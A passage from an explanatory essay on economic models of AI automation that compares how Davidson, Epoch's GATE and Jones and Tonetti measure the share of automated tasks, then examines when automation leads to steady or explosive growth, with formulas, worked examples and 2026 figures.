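Davidson used the estimate to filter his simulations. He ran 10,000 with randomly drawn settings, and some draws implied that AI was already far more capable than it was. For example, if full automation takes 10³⁰ FLOP and the effective FLOP gap is 7 orders of magnitude, AI could do 20 percent of tasks at 10²³ FLOP, which the largest training run of 2022 had already passed.

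He rejected any draw in which AI could already readily automate more than 1 percent of the economy or more than 5 percent of research and development (R&D), and drew again until both limits were met. He didn't redraw the requirement for full automation, because the Bio Anchors estimate behind it already allowed for the weakness of existing AI, and adjusting it again would have counted the same evidence twice. In the example, he would keep the requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP and replace the gap of 7 OOMs with a smaller one.

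Wide gaps fail these tests much more often than narrow ones, so the median gap falls from 4 OOMs to 3.3. According to Davidson, this shortens the median takeoff from about 5 years to about 4. The size of the change makes sense. In his best-guess simulation, effective compute grows by an average of 0.8 OOMs a year, and at that speed 3.3 OOMs take 4.1 years. (His median falls further, to about three years, because research may be easier to automate than other work.)

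### From a share of income to a share of tasks

Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks. AI does 20 of them and people do the other 80. AI is so plentiful that it produces ten units of output on each of its tasks for every unit people produce on each of theirs.

If σ is 0.5, a unit of an automated task sells for a hundredth as much as a unit of a human task, because the price ratio is 10 to the power of −1/σ. Ten units at a hundredth of the price bring in a tenth of the income. So if there are 100 tasks and each human task brings in 1 dollar, the 20 automated tasks bring in 10 cents each. AI's share of income is then 2 dollars out of 82, or about 2.4 percent, even though it does 20 percent of the tasks.

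The general formula, which follows from the equation Jones and Tonetti use for a task's share of income, is

$$\frac{\text{AI's income}}{\text{people's income}} = \frac{f}{1-f} \times q^{-\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}}$$

Here q is AI's output on each automated task divided by people's output on each remaining task. If q is 1, AI's share of income equals f. If q is above 1 and σ is below 1, AI's share of income is smaller than f.

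The result is very sensitive to σ. In the example, AI would earn 7.3 percent of income with σ at 2/3, Davidson's preferred value, but only 0.1 percent with σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use. It is also sensitive to q. With σ at 0.5 and AI producing 100 times as much per task as people, AI would earn about 0.25 percent.

Low revenue could therefore mean that AI is able to do very little, or that it does a lot so cheaply that nobody has to pay much for it. To tell which, we need to know how much of each automated task AI produces, and we can't work that out from revenue alone.

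### Working backwards from spending on computing

Epoch's researchers try to account for this abundance by fixing σ, the capital stock and the other settings, then looking for the initial share of automated tasks at which compute spending in GATE, as a share of world output, matches the real figure. *GATE* calls this initial share a "latent variable", meaning one that nobody can observe directly.

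The GATE paper describes the target as today's spending, but its appendix uses an older figure. Compute's share of world output rose from nothing to 0.1 percent by the 2000s, which in GATE's production function implies that computers had automated 10 percent of tasks. The appendix supports the 10 percent with Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), who found a net change of about 10 percent in the task content of US production between 1987 and 2017. Their study is weaker support because it measures a change over thirty years, not the total at the end, and covers machines in general, not just computers.

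*GATE* assumes that at the start of 2025 the world has 3.6 billion workers and 10²⁸ FLOP a year for running AI. By a rough calculation from its settings, if AI does the easiest tenth of tasks, that is enough compute for thousands of digital workers for every person on a typical remaining task. With σ at 0.61 and labour earning 65 percent of output, compute this abundant would earn only about 0.02 percent of world output, or 23 billion dollars a year.

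Actual spending was about 200 billion dollars, or 0.18 percent of output. With 10²⁸ FLOP a year, the model matches that figure if the initial share of automated tasks is about 20 percent, which is twice the default and the top of the range that Epoch's researchers suggest. The same calculation gives the default of 10 percent if compute's share of output is 0.1 percent and the world has about 10²⁷ FLOP a year, so the default seems to describe a period before 2025.

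This method also depends on how much computation it takes to replace a person. The initial share that matches 2025 spending falls from about 37 percent to 7 percent as the computation required for the easiest task rises from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a year, the range that Epoch's researchers give.

### Counting every machine since 1950

Jones and Tonetti wanted to measure automation by every kind of machine. They considered hiring research assistants to go through the historical literature on each industry, but instead used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports.

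They first asked it for a list of essential tasks in each industry. In the prompt for motor vehicles, for example, they asked for 100 tasks, such as assembling engines and fitting windscreens. Each had to be a task that people could do in principle and that carmakers needed in 1950 as well as now. They then asked what percentage of each task machines did in 1957, 1967 and so on up to 2017, and averaged the answers with equal weights.

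For US private business as a whole, they report these shares:

| Year | Share of tasks done by capital | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 35% |
| 1975 | 55% | 33% |
| 2000 | 72% | 33% |
| 2023 | 81% | 42% |

Machines' share of tasks rose by 48 percentage points, but their share of income rose by only 7. The formula for income shares can explain this without extreme assumptions. With σ at 0.3, machines that do 81 percent of tasks earn 42 percent of income if their output of each task is only about twice people's output of each remaining task.

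Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and their paper is still a preliminary version. A language model may have little evidence for estimating how far carmakers had automated a particular task in 1957. The prompt for motor vehicles also includes an instruction to consider the fraction of farms that have automated each task, presumably left over from the prompt for agriculture. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the prompts and repeat the exercise many times, which would at least show how much the answers vary.

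They also tested a case in which automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated. In their main results, machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Halving the speed of automation lowers this minimum to 0.1 points, so one of their main findings depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates.

In *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, Benjamin Jones and Liu (2024) instead infer the automated share from industry data. In their model, automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, while improving the machines that already do tasks lowers it, so data on income and productivity can help separate the two. But Jones and Tonetti point out that this assumes automation and better machines are the only sources of productivity growth. If productivity also rose because people became better at their jobs, the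 method would attribute that growth to machines. Jones and Tonetti allow for other sources, but need the language model's estimates to do so.

### Why 1, 10 and 81 percent can all be right

For example, machines took over grain threshing long ago. Jones and Tonetti count it as an automated task and include it in their 81 percent. Davidson gives it almost no weight, because hardly anyone earned a living from threshing by hand in 2020. The same is true of every other task that machines had already taken over, so his automated share had to start close to zero.

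Suppose, for simplicity, that the 19 percent of tasks Jones and Tonetti leave to people are all cognitive and equally well paid. When AI can do 20 percent of these, Davidson's share is 20 percent. If firms hand those tasks over to AI, Jones and Tonetti's share rises from 81 to about 85 percent. Davidson's interval from 20 to 100 percent would then cover the last 15 percentage points on their scale.

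GATE's 10 percent falls between the other two figures because it includes tasks that computers had already taken over, such as reading printed characters, but not tasks that tractors had taken over.

Slow adoption can distort all three figures. It lowers Jones and Tonetti's share by definition. Davidson and the Epoch researchers want to measure what AI could do, but both base their estimates on actual spending.

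### The same calculations with 2026 figures

AI companies' revenue has grown sharply since 2023. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026). Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). Together the two companies would earn about $135 billion a year. Both figures project recent sales over a full year, and the total excludes competitors such as Google.

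Extending GATE's figure for world output by about 3 percent a year gives about 115 trillion dollars in 2026, of which labour earns roughly 57 trillion. The 135 billion is about 0.2 percent of that 57 trillion. By Davidson's method, AI would have to be worth about four times what these two companies charge for it to have automated 1 percent of tasks. In 2023, it would have had to be worth 5 to 50 times the revenue of the whole market.

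His conclusion is therefore less secure than it was. The table shows the automated share that 0.2 percent of labour income implies if AI produces more per task than people do:

| AI's output per task, compared with people's | Implied share, σ = 0.5 | Implied share, σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 times | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 100 times | 19% | 2.3% |

Productivity statistics offer a rough check. Davidson estimates that automating 1 percent of tasks adds about 0.5 percent to output. Researchers at the St. Louis Fed estimated that US labour productivity was 1.9 percentage points above its earlier trend. If AI caused all of this, which is unlikely, it would have automated almost 4 percent of tasks. A share of a few percent by Davidson's definition therefore looks plausible for 2026, but the true figure could easily be lower, or higher if companies have been slow to use what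 AI can do.

GATE's method instead requires a figure for spending on computing. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the four companies' investment plans after their first-quarter results. The 725 billion dollars is about 0.6 percent of world output. It includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out other companies that build data centres. But Epoch's researchers based their 200 billion dollars on the same kind of figure, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

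The calculation also needs the amount of computing power available to run AI. The table shows the result if this has not changed since the start of 2025 and if it has grown tenfold, which is only a guess:

| Money used in the calculation | Share of world output | Implied share, 10²⁸ FLOP a year | Implied share, 10²⁹ FLOP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned investment, $725 billion | 0.63% | 27% | 36% |
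| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, $135 billion | 0.12% | 18% | 26% |

These shares are roughly 100 times the 0.2 percent we get by reading f directly from revenue. Most of the gap comes from GATE's assumption that digital workers are extremely plentiful on the tasks AI can do. Under that assumption, even a small income implies many automated tasks. The choice between revenue and investment explains only a small part of the gap, since GATE's method gives 18 to 26 percent even with the revenue figure.

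That assumption is reasonable for reading printed characters but much less convincing for writing software, where customers pay a lot for the best models and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to get more chips. Much of the investment is also meant for future AI. A company that builds a data centre in 2026 expects to use it for years, to run systems that may do far more than today's, so the cost of building it is a poor measure of current AI revenue. For both reasons, 27 to 36 percent is probably far too high an estimate of what AI can do today.

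### What a wrong starting share does to the forecast

In Davidson's simulations, setting the limit too low makes the forecast interval too short. If AI could already automate 3 percent of tasks, a limit of 1 percent would wrongly reject some draws, mostly ones with wide gaps. But the whole rule shortens the median interval by only about a year, so raising the limit from 1 to 3 percent would restore only part of that.

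The 5 percent limit for research may need a larger change. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic rated its Claude models as leading 26 percent of its AI research. Leading 26 percent of research isn't the same as readily automating 26 percent of research tasks, but the rating makes the 5 percent limit hard to defend for simulations that start in 2026.

Anyone who updates the limit should also update the size of the largest training run. If developers train AI with 100 times as much compute and it can still do only 1 or 2 percent of tasks, they have moved two orders of magnitude closer to the compute needed for full automation without reaching 20 percent. For any given requirement for full automation, the remaining 80 percent of tasks must then fit into a smaller range of compute. A share that stays low while training runs grow is therefore evidence for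 a later but faster takeoff.

In GATE, a higher initial share leaves fewer tasks to spread over the gap, so each OOM adds fewer of them. With the default gap of about 5.9 OOMs, the effect on the interval is as follows:

| Initial share | OOMs from 20 to 100 percent | Years at 0.8 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 5.9 | 7.4 |

A twentyfold difference in the initial share changes the interval from 20 to 100 percent of tasks by less than a quarter. It has a larger effect on when that interval begins. If the initial share is 1 percent rather than 20 percent, AI needs another 1.1 OOMs after automation starts to rise before it can do 20 percent of tasks.

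A higher starting share doesn't by itself bring full automation much closer, because both models set the compute required for full automation separately. It mainly spreads the remaining automation over more of the compute increase still needed. Davidson finds that if the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap between 20 and 100 percent automation lengthens takeoff but indirectly brings full automation forward, because AI starts helping with research earlier.

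The worst errors come from using one model's share in another. If someone started GATE at Jones and Tonetti's 81 percent, only 19 percent of tasks would remain for the whole gap, and each OOM would add about 3 percentage points instead of 15. AI progress would appear to be a fifth as fast, only because the definition of an automated task had changed.

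## How can automation keep rising without growth exploding?

Machines have been taking over human tasks for at least two centuries. Yet US economic growth and capital's share of income were both fairly steady for most of the twentieth century. Early task-based models don't fit this history well. In a simple version of Zeira's model, where σ is exactly 1, more automation raises both capital's share and the long-run growth rate. If general technology improves by 1 percent a year, output per person grows by 1.5 percent a year when machines do a third of the tasks and by 3 percent when they do two thirds.

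In Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), the automated share f can stay constant if people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues instead let f rise towards 100 percent and still get steady growth, because σ is below 1 and the remaining human tasks are essential.

### Why automation acts like better labour

In their model, one unit of labour produces one unit of any task. One unit of capital also produces one unit, but only of an automated task. The economy spreads its capital, K, evenly over the automated tasks and its labour, L, evenly over the rest, so each automated task gets K/f and each human task gets L/(1 − f). Leaving aside general technology, output is

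$$Y = \left[f\left(\frac{K}{f}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-f)\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Collecting the terms in f gives

$$Y = \left[(BK)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (CL)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}, \quad B = \left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}, \quad C = \left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

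BK is the effective amount of capital and CL the effective amount of labour. When f rises, C rises and B falls. Automation therefore has the same effect as making workers more productive and capital less so, even though nobody has become better at any task. (C is also the ceiling on output with unlimited AI, from the earlier arithmetic.)

Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers and 1,800 machines, with σ at 0.5. Machines do 75 of the tasks at first, then become able to do five more. Later, the economy builds another 1,400 machines. Output is 1 when the economy produces one unit of every task.

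| | Machines per automated task | Workers per human task | Output | Capital's share of income | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 tasks automated | 24 | 4 | 10.7 | 33% | 7.1 |
| 80 tasks automated, 1,800 machines | 22.5 | 5 | 13.2 | 47% | 7.0 |
| 80 tasks automated, 3,200 machines | 40 | 5 | 16.7 | 33% | 11.1 |

Automating the five tasks puts 25 percent more labour on each remaining human task and 6 percent less capital on each automated one. Output rises by 24 percent because the human tasks are the bottleneck. This happens only if each automated task has more capital than each human task has labour. If it had less, spreading capital over more tasks would lower output.

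In Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, switching from workers to machines adds nothing to output at the moment it happens, because firms switch when the two cost the same. In this example, a machine already costs a thirty-sixth as much as a worker before the switch, and firms use workers only because machines can't do the five tasks. Output therefore rises as soon as machines can do them.

### Steady growth from a shrinking human share

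Now suppose that machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year. (This θ has nothing to do with Nakamura and Zeira's θ, which measures substitution.) The automated share then follows

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \theta(1-f)$$

The human share, 1 − f, shrinks at the rate θ, so f gets ever closer to 100 percent without reaching it. C equals 1/(1 − f) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). Since 1/(1 − f) grows at the rate θ, effective labour grows at θ/(1 − σ). B falls towards 1 and stops mattering.

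Aghion and colleagues assume a constant workforce and a constant rate of investment. If there is no other technical progress, capital ends up growing as fast as effective labour, and output grows at the same rate as both:

$$\text{long-run growth} = \frac{\theta}{1-\sigma}$$

With θ at 1 percent a year and σ at 0.5, growth is 2 percent a year. At the same θ, going from 20 to 90 percent automation takes ln 8 / 0.01, or about 208 years, because the human share of tasks has to fall from 80 to 10 percent, a factor of eight.

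| Automated share (f) | Years since 20% | Effective labour, as a multiple of its level at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 | 2.6 |
| 75% | 116 | 10 |
| 90% | 208 | 64 |
| 99% | 438 | 6,400 |

Each halving of the human share takes 69 years and multiplies effective labour by four. Automating the last few tasks still brings far larger gains than automating the first few, but it happens much more slowly. The automated share rises by 0.8 percentage points a year at 20 percent automation, but by only 0.1 points a year at 90 percent. This slowdown exactly offsets the larger gain per task, so growth stays at 2 percent.

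### Why it takes centuries here and years in the compute-based models

Davidson's median for going from 20 to 100 percent is about three years. Different definitions of f don't explain the contrast. Aghion and colleagues count every machine, while Davidson counts only AI, but with a constant θ the time depends only on the factor by which the human share shrinks. Going from 20 to 90 percent on Davidson's scale also cuts that share by a factor of eight, so it would take the same 208 years.

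This is because Aghion and colleagues choose the value of θ. Their model of goods production has no chips, training runs or software research that could change it. In Davidson's framework and GATE, rising effective compute raises f, and effective compute rises quickly.

Suppose each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute lets AI automate another 20 percentage points of tasks, and effective compute grows by 0.8 OOMs a year, the average in Davidson's best-guess simulation. AI then automates another 16 percentage points each year. That is a fifth of the remaining tasks when f is 20 percent and two fifths when f is 60 percent. Once f passes 84 percent, AI automates the rest within a year. In these models, the share of remaining tasks automated each year, which is the equivalent of θ, starts large and keeps rising.

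For θ to stay at 1 percent under the same assumptions, effective compute would have to grow about 10 percent a year when f is 20 percent, slowing to about 1 percent a year by the time f is 90 percent. In Davidson's model, it grows about 3.5-fold a year even before wake-up, so each OOM takes a little over 1.8 years. At that growth rate, θ could stay at 1 percent only if each OOM automated very few additional tasks. At 0.8 points a year, the first OOM beyond the 20 percent mark would add only about 1.5 points of tasks instead of 20, and later ones would add even less.

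### Why labour can keep most of the income

People do a vanishing share of the tasks on the steady path, but they don't earn a vanishing share of the income. The ratio between the two incomes is

$$\frac{\text{capital's income}}{\text{labour's income}} = \left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\left(\frac{L}{K}\right)^{\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}}$$

Capital accumulation can offset the rise in capital's share of income that automation causes. In the economy with 100 tasks, automating five more raises capital's share from 33 to 47 percent. The extra 1,400 machines then produce more of every automated task, but because σ is below 1, the prices of those tasks fall by more than the quantities rise. Spending on them therefore falls as a share of income, which brings capital's share back to 33 percent.

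Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with rapid productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those where productivity grows slowly, including many services, take up more of it. In the model, human work as a whole corresponds to an industry with slow productivity growth.

On the steady path, the two effects eventually balance. In the simulation that Aghion and colleagues run, effective labour grows by 2 percent a year and no tasks are automated at the start. Capital's share rises from zero and levels off at about one third, so labour keeps about two thirds even when machines do almost everything. The level depends on investment:

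$$\text{capital's share in the long run} = \left(\frac{\text{growth rate} + \text{depreciation rate}}{\text{investment rate}}\right)^{\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}}$$

For example, if σ is 0.5, growth is 2 percent a year, machines wear out at 5 percent a year and the economy invests 21 percent of its output, capital's share settles at (2 + 5)/21, or one third.

Workers can lose income along the way even when the share is stable. In the 100-task economy, total wages dip from 7.1 to 7.0 after the five tasks are automated, and rise to 11.1 only once there are more machines. The model also assumes that displaced workers move to new tasks at once. In a different model, Acemoglu finds that saving more can increase automation, which at first lowers wages and later slows their growth. Wages in the example recover because more machines are built, so the recovery could be weaker if those machines also took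 over more tasks.

The result also fails if automation is too fast. In a footnote, Aghion and colleagues credit the economist Pascual Restrepo with working out that capital's share rises to 100 percent when θ is high enough relative to investment. With the investment and depreciation rates above, this happens when θ exceeds 8 percent a year, a pace that takes automation from 20 to 90 percent of tasks in 26 years. Effective labour then grows faster than the economy can build machines, so machines become the bottleneck, and growth approaches 16 percent a year, the investment rate minus depreciation.

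Going from 20 to 90 percent of tasks in four years, roughly the speed of the compute-based models, would require a θ of about 52 percent. At that speed, this model's equations predict that labour's share would fall towards zero, so we can't combine its labour share of two thirds with Davidson's timeline.

### Better machines and bursts of automation

On the steady path, automation is the only kind of technical progress, so the machines themselves never improve. A farm that replaced its oxen with a tractor would use the same model of tractor for ever. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge this as a shortcoming.

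They therefore run a second simulation in which general technology improves by 2 percent a year. They choose the path of f so that capital's share stays constant for 150 years, which requires automation to slow down at exactly the right rate. Growth doesn't stay constant, though. It accelerates, because on this path

$$\text{growth of output} = \text{growth of general technology} + f \times \text{growth of capital}$$

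As f rises, a given increase in capital adds more to output, and the extra output allows more investment in capital. The simulation stops automating new tasks after year 150. The tasks that people still do then limit output again, and growth falls back towards 2 percent.

In a third simulation, automation comes in bursts. Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year for thirty years, then none for the next thirty, and the cycle repeats. General technology improves by 0.4 percent a year throughout. Growth and capital's share tend to rise during the bursts, and capital's share falls during the pauses. Around year 100, capital's share is high but growth is low, which Aghion and colleagues compare with the United States in the years before they wrote.

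They describe the resemblance as superficial, and it is weak evidence that automation happened this way, because a modeller who can choose any path for f can match many histories. By changing the settings, they can get a wide range of outcomes, including one in which capital's share later rises instead of falling.

Benjamin Jones and Liu's model produces steady growth while machines improve, without requiring f to approach 100 percent. Jones and Tonetti explain that this is possible because automation and better machines push capital's share in opposite directions. In the notation above, automation reduces effective capital by spreading it over more tasks, and better machines increase it. If the two effects cancel, only effective labour grows, and growth can be steady with constant income shares.

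With θ at 1 percent and σ at 0.5 again, automation reduces B by 0.5 percent a year when f is 80 percent, so machines that improve by 0.5 percent a year exactly make up for it. When f is 50 percent, they have to improve by 2 percent a year. Aghion and colleagues had noticed this possibility but thought such an exact match unlikely in practice. Benjamin Jones and Liu go further by modeling automation as a result of innovation, rather than just assuming its pace.

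US data show that spreading capital over more tasks can have a large effect. Jones and Tonetti calculate that between 1950 and 2023, the effective productivity of labour in private business grew by 2.3 percent a year, while that of capital fell by 1.0 percent a year. Capital's effective productivity probably fell because firms spread their capital over new tasks faster than machines improved, since machines are unlikely to have become worse over that period. In agriculture and computer manufacturing, however, the effective productivity of capital rose.

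### Which assumptions other economists reject

Nakamura and Zeira reject a σ below 1. If σ is above 1, automation's effects on effective capital and effective labour are reversed, and enough machines can make up for a shortage of human work, so the remaining tasks don't hold growth back. Most other modellers keep σ below 1, but growth still depends on its exact value. With θ at 1 percent, long-run growth is 1.4 percent a year if σ is 0.3 and 3 percent if σ is 2/3.

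Historical data provide some support for assuming that θ is constant. Using task shares they got from ChatGPT, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in US private business took over an average of 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, with only a slight slowdown since 2000. With σ at 0.3, the formula then gives effective labour growth of 2.4 percent a year, close to the 2.3 percent they measure. If machines kept taking over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, going from 20 to 90 percent of tasks automated would take about 122 years.

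But industries differed widely from the average. The rate was 1.6 percent a year in retail and 4.2 percent in computer manufacturing, and it rose substantially over time in the software industry. If AI makes the rest of the economy more like the software industry, a constant θ based on the past seventy years will be too low.

Aghion and colleagues don't claim to know how θ will behave. They write that economists lack the knowledge to choose between detailed assumptions about automation, so they treat its path as given. They do the same when they apply the model to research. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Technology then grows at

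$$\frac{\theta/(1-\sigma) + \text{growth in the number of researchers}}{1-\varphi}$$

where φ measures how much existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. If ideas get harder to find and φ is −1, then with θ at 1 percent, σ at 0.5 and no growth in the number of researchers, technology improves by 1 percent a year. Automation can thus take the place of population growth as a source of progress without making growth explode. In slides on the model, Aghion and colleagues point out that this assumes automation happens at "just the right rate", and they ask whether automation might itself depend on a growing population.

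On the steady path, people always have some tasks left to do. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which machines do everything, and find that fully automating production, even without automating research, would dramatically raise growth and lower labour's share of income. Aghion and colleagues also get accelerating growth when they assume full automation, so their steady result depends on f never reaching 100 percent.

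The most disputed assumption is that automation doesn't speed itself up. Davidson and Epoch's researchers both reject it, since automation in their models increases effective compute. Jones and Tonetti agree with Aghion and colleagues that weak links hold growth back, but in their model automating research tasks produces more ideas, which improve machines so that they can take over more tasks. Growth then accelerates, but the remaining human tasks keep the acceleration slow.

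## Does explosive growth require every task to be automated?

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is exactly 1, growth can explode while people still do some of the work. If σ is below 1, growth can't explode when the automated share of tasks levels off below 100 percent, even at 99 percent, but it can if the share approaches 100 percent fast enough, even without reaching it. Automating every task isn't always enough, because ideas may become harder to find faster than automation speeds up research.

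### Two kinds of explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite at all times. In Type II, output becomes infinite within a finite time.

Suppose an economy grows by 2 percent a year. If its growth rate doubles every 35 years, growth reaches 4 percent, then 8, then 16, but output is still finite at every date. This is a Type I explosion. If the growth rate instead rises in proportion to output, output doubles after 25 years, again after another 12.5, and again after about six more. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into 50 years and output becomes infinite. This is a Type II explosion.

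No real economy can produce infinite output, so a Type II result means growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. People who predict a "singularity" don't always mean the same type. According to Aghion and colleagues, Vernor Vinge appears to have predicted Type II, while Ray Kurzweil, who expects a singularity around 2045, appears to mean Type I.

### Automating all production or all research

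If machines do every task in the production of goods, output no longer depends on labour. It equals technology multiplied by capital, Y = AK, and

$$\text{growth of output} = g + sA - \delta$$

where g is the growth rate of technology, s is the share of output that the economy invests and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. Suppose that a machine produces a third of its own value each year, so A is 1/3. If g is 2 percent, s is 21 percent and δ is 5 percent, growth starts at 4 percent a year. It reaches 11 percent after 35 years and 25 percent after 70, because better technology lets the same machines produce more new machines. This is a Type I explosion.

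Now suppose that people make all the goods but machines do all the research. New ideas then arrive at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = K A^{\varphi}$$

φ measures how much existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. Better ideas raise output, which pays for more machines, which find more ideas. Aghion and colleagues show that this feedback loop leads to a Type II explosion if φ is above zero. If φ is zero, growth settles at a steady rate, and if φ is negative, growth slows.

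Fully automating research may therefore not be enough for explosive growth. Aghion and colleagues cite evidence that ideas have been getting harder to find. This may be partly because researchers have to learn more than their predecessors did before they can add anything new, and AI might absorb that knowledge much faster. But the easiest discoveries have also already been made, which limits AI as much as people.

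Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone might not raise growth dramatically, while automating production alone would do so under almost any standard assumptions. If machines can do all the work of building machines, doubling their number doubles how many new ones they can build, but the number of new ideas may not rise in proportion to the number of researchers.

Machines may not even need to take over all of production. Citing Mookherjee and Ray (2022), Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where machines build all the machines but people still help make consumer goods. Suppose σ is 1 for consumer goods and machines do a third of the tasks. If the stock of machines grows by 30 percent a year, consumption grows by 10 percent a year, and labour's share of income stays constant. But if σ is below 1, the tasks people do hold consumption back. Trammell and Korinek treat this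 economy as a special case because it depends heavily on σ being exactly 1.

Natural resources could keep growth from exploding but still leave it very fast. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which land and other resources earn a fixed 5 percent of income. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, full automation in their formula raises long-run growth from about 1.5 percent a year to a constant 20 percent. They don't expect a harder limit soon, since the world uses less than a five-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun.

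### How much automation is enough when σ is 1

Aghion and colleagues also consider an economy that has automated only part of its production and part of its research. With a fixed number of workers and researchers, output and new ideas follow

$$Y \propto A^{e} K^{a}, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto K^{b} A^{\varphi}$$

Here a is the automated share of tasks in goods production and b is the automated share in research. Because σ is 1, these are also capital's shares in the two activities. The exponent e measures the effect of ideas on output. If e is 1, doubling A doubles what the same people and machines can produce. (Aghion and colleagues write a, b and e as α, β and σ, so σ isn't the elasticity in this part of their chapter.)

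Suppose the economy builds machines until capital is in constant proportion to output. Replacing Y with K in the first formula then gives

$$K \propto A^{\frac{e}{1-a}}$$

Putting this into the second formula and dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

$$\text{growth of } A \propto A^{\frac{eb}{1-a} - (1-\varphi)}$$

The first term in the exponent is the boost from better technology paying for more machines to do research. The second is the drag from further ideas requiring more effort. If the boost is larger, growth speeds up as technology improves. Growth therefore explodes when

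$$eb > (1-a)(1-\varphi)$$

This derivation is a shortcut because capital takes time to catch up with technology. A full proof gives the same threshold and shows that the explosion is Type II. The published chapter's proof has a mistake in its last step, but in an annotated copy, Charles Jones credits Phil Trammell with a correct proof.

The table shows what the threshold requires when e is 1. The second column gives the increase in research effort needed to keep technology growing at the same rate after it doubles.

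| φ | Research needed after technology doubles | Required b if a is 1/3 | Required a if b is 1/2 | Required a if b is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | Above 2/3 | Above 1/2 | Above 0 |
| −1 | 4 times | Impossible | Above 3/4 | Above 1/2 |
| −2 | 8 times | Impossible | Above 5/6 | Above 2/3 |

If φ is zero and machines do a third of goods production, growth explodes only if machines also do more than two thirds of research. If φ is −2 and machines still do a third of production, even fully automating research isn't enough, because b, the share of research done by machines, would have to be above 2 and can't exceed 1. With φ at −2, growth would explode if machines did all of the research and more than two thirds of goods production. Automating production helps because an economy that relies more on machines can turn better technology into more capital.

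These thresholds apply only if σ is exactly 1. At that value, enough machines can make up for any shortage of people. With σ above 1, growth can explode under fairly general conditions without any further automation. Aghion and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer a σ below 1, and the evidence also suggests that σ is below 1.

### Why the speed of automation matters when σ is below 1

Aghion and colleagues write that if σ is below 1, growth explodes only if machines can do all tasks. This is correct when the share of automated tasks is fixed, because the tasks left to people limit output.

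As f rises, so does the ceiling. When machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth is steady. For growth to explode, automation has to speed up as technology improves. A simple way to represent this is to have the human share shrink by the same fraction with every doubling of technology, however long the doubling takes:

$$1 - f = A^{-\mu}$$

Suppose μ is 1 and σ is 0.5. Each doubling of technology then halves the human share of research tasks and quadruples the ceiling on research output. If φ is zero, each doubling only doubles the research needed to keep technology growing at the same rate. As long as there are enough machines to keep research close to its ceiling, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and technology becomes infinite in finite time.

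People still have some research to do until the singularity, when their share of the tasks reaches zero. Progress could therefore explode before AI can do everything, which doesn't contradict Aghion and colleagues' claim about a fixed share.

### Feedback across the economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. The model has a technological feedback loop, in which advances in different research sectors reinforce one another, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if their combined strength exceeds the diminishing returns to research.

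The threshold for σ at 1 has the same structure if we rewrite it as

$$\varphi + \frac{eb}{1-a} > 1$$

The first term represents how much existing ideas help in finding new ones, and the second represents the economic loop. Neither has to be above 1 by itself.

Having several research sectors strengthens the technological loop. Suppose that doubling all past research on software and chips yields 0.8 doublings of software efficiency and 0.3 doublings of chip performance. Both gains increase the number of AI researchers that a laboratory can run, so that number doubles 1.1 times. This is more than enough for the next doubling of research, though neither gain would be enough alone.

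In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and 5 percent of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They describe the simulation as simple and calibrate it to trends in AI progress. The 5 percent is close to the few percent of tasks that AI could plausibly automate in 2026, by Tom Davidson's earlier definition. Fully automating software research is the harder condition to meet. The six-year figure assumes this automation, so it is not a forecast of when a singularity would happen.

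Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks don't overturn the result "if task automation advances sufficiently fast", because as humans do a smaller share of the tasks, the ceiling on output can rise faster than diminishing returns slow progress. Whether AI research is moving fast enough is an empirical question.

### Two conditions for an explosion in AI research

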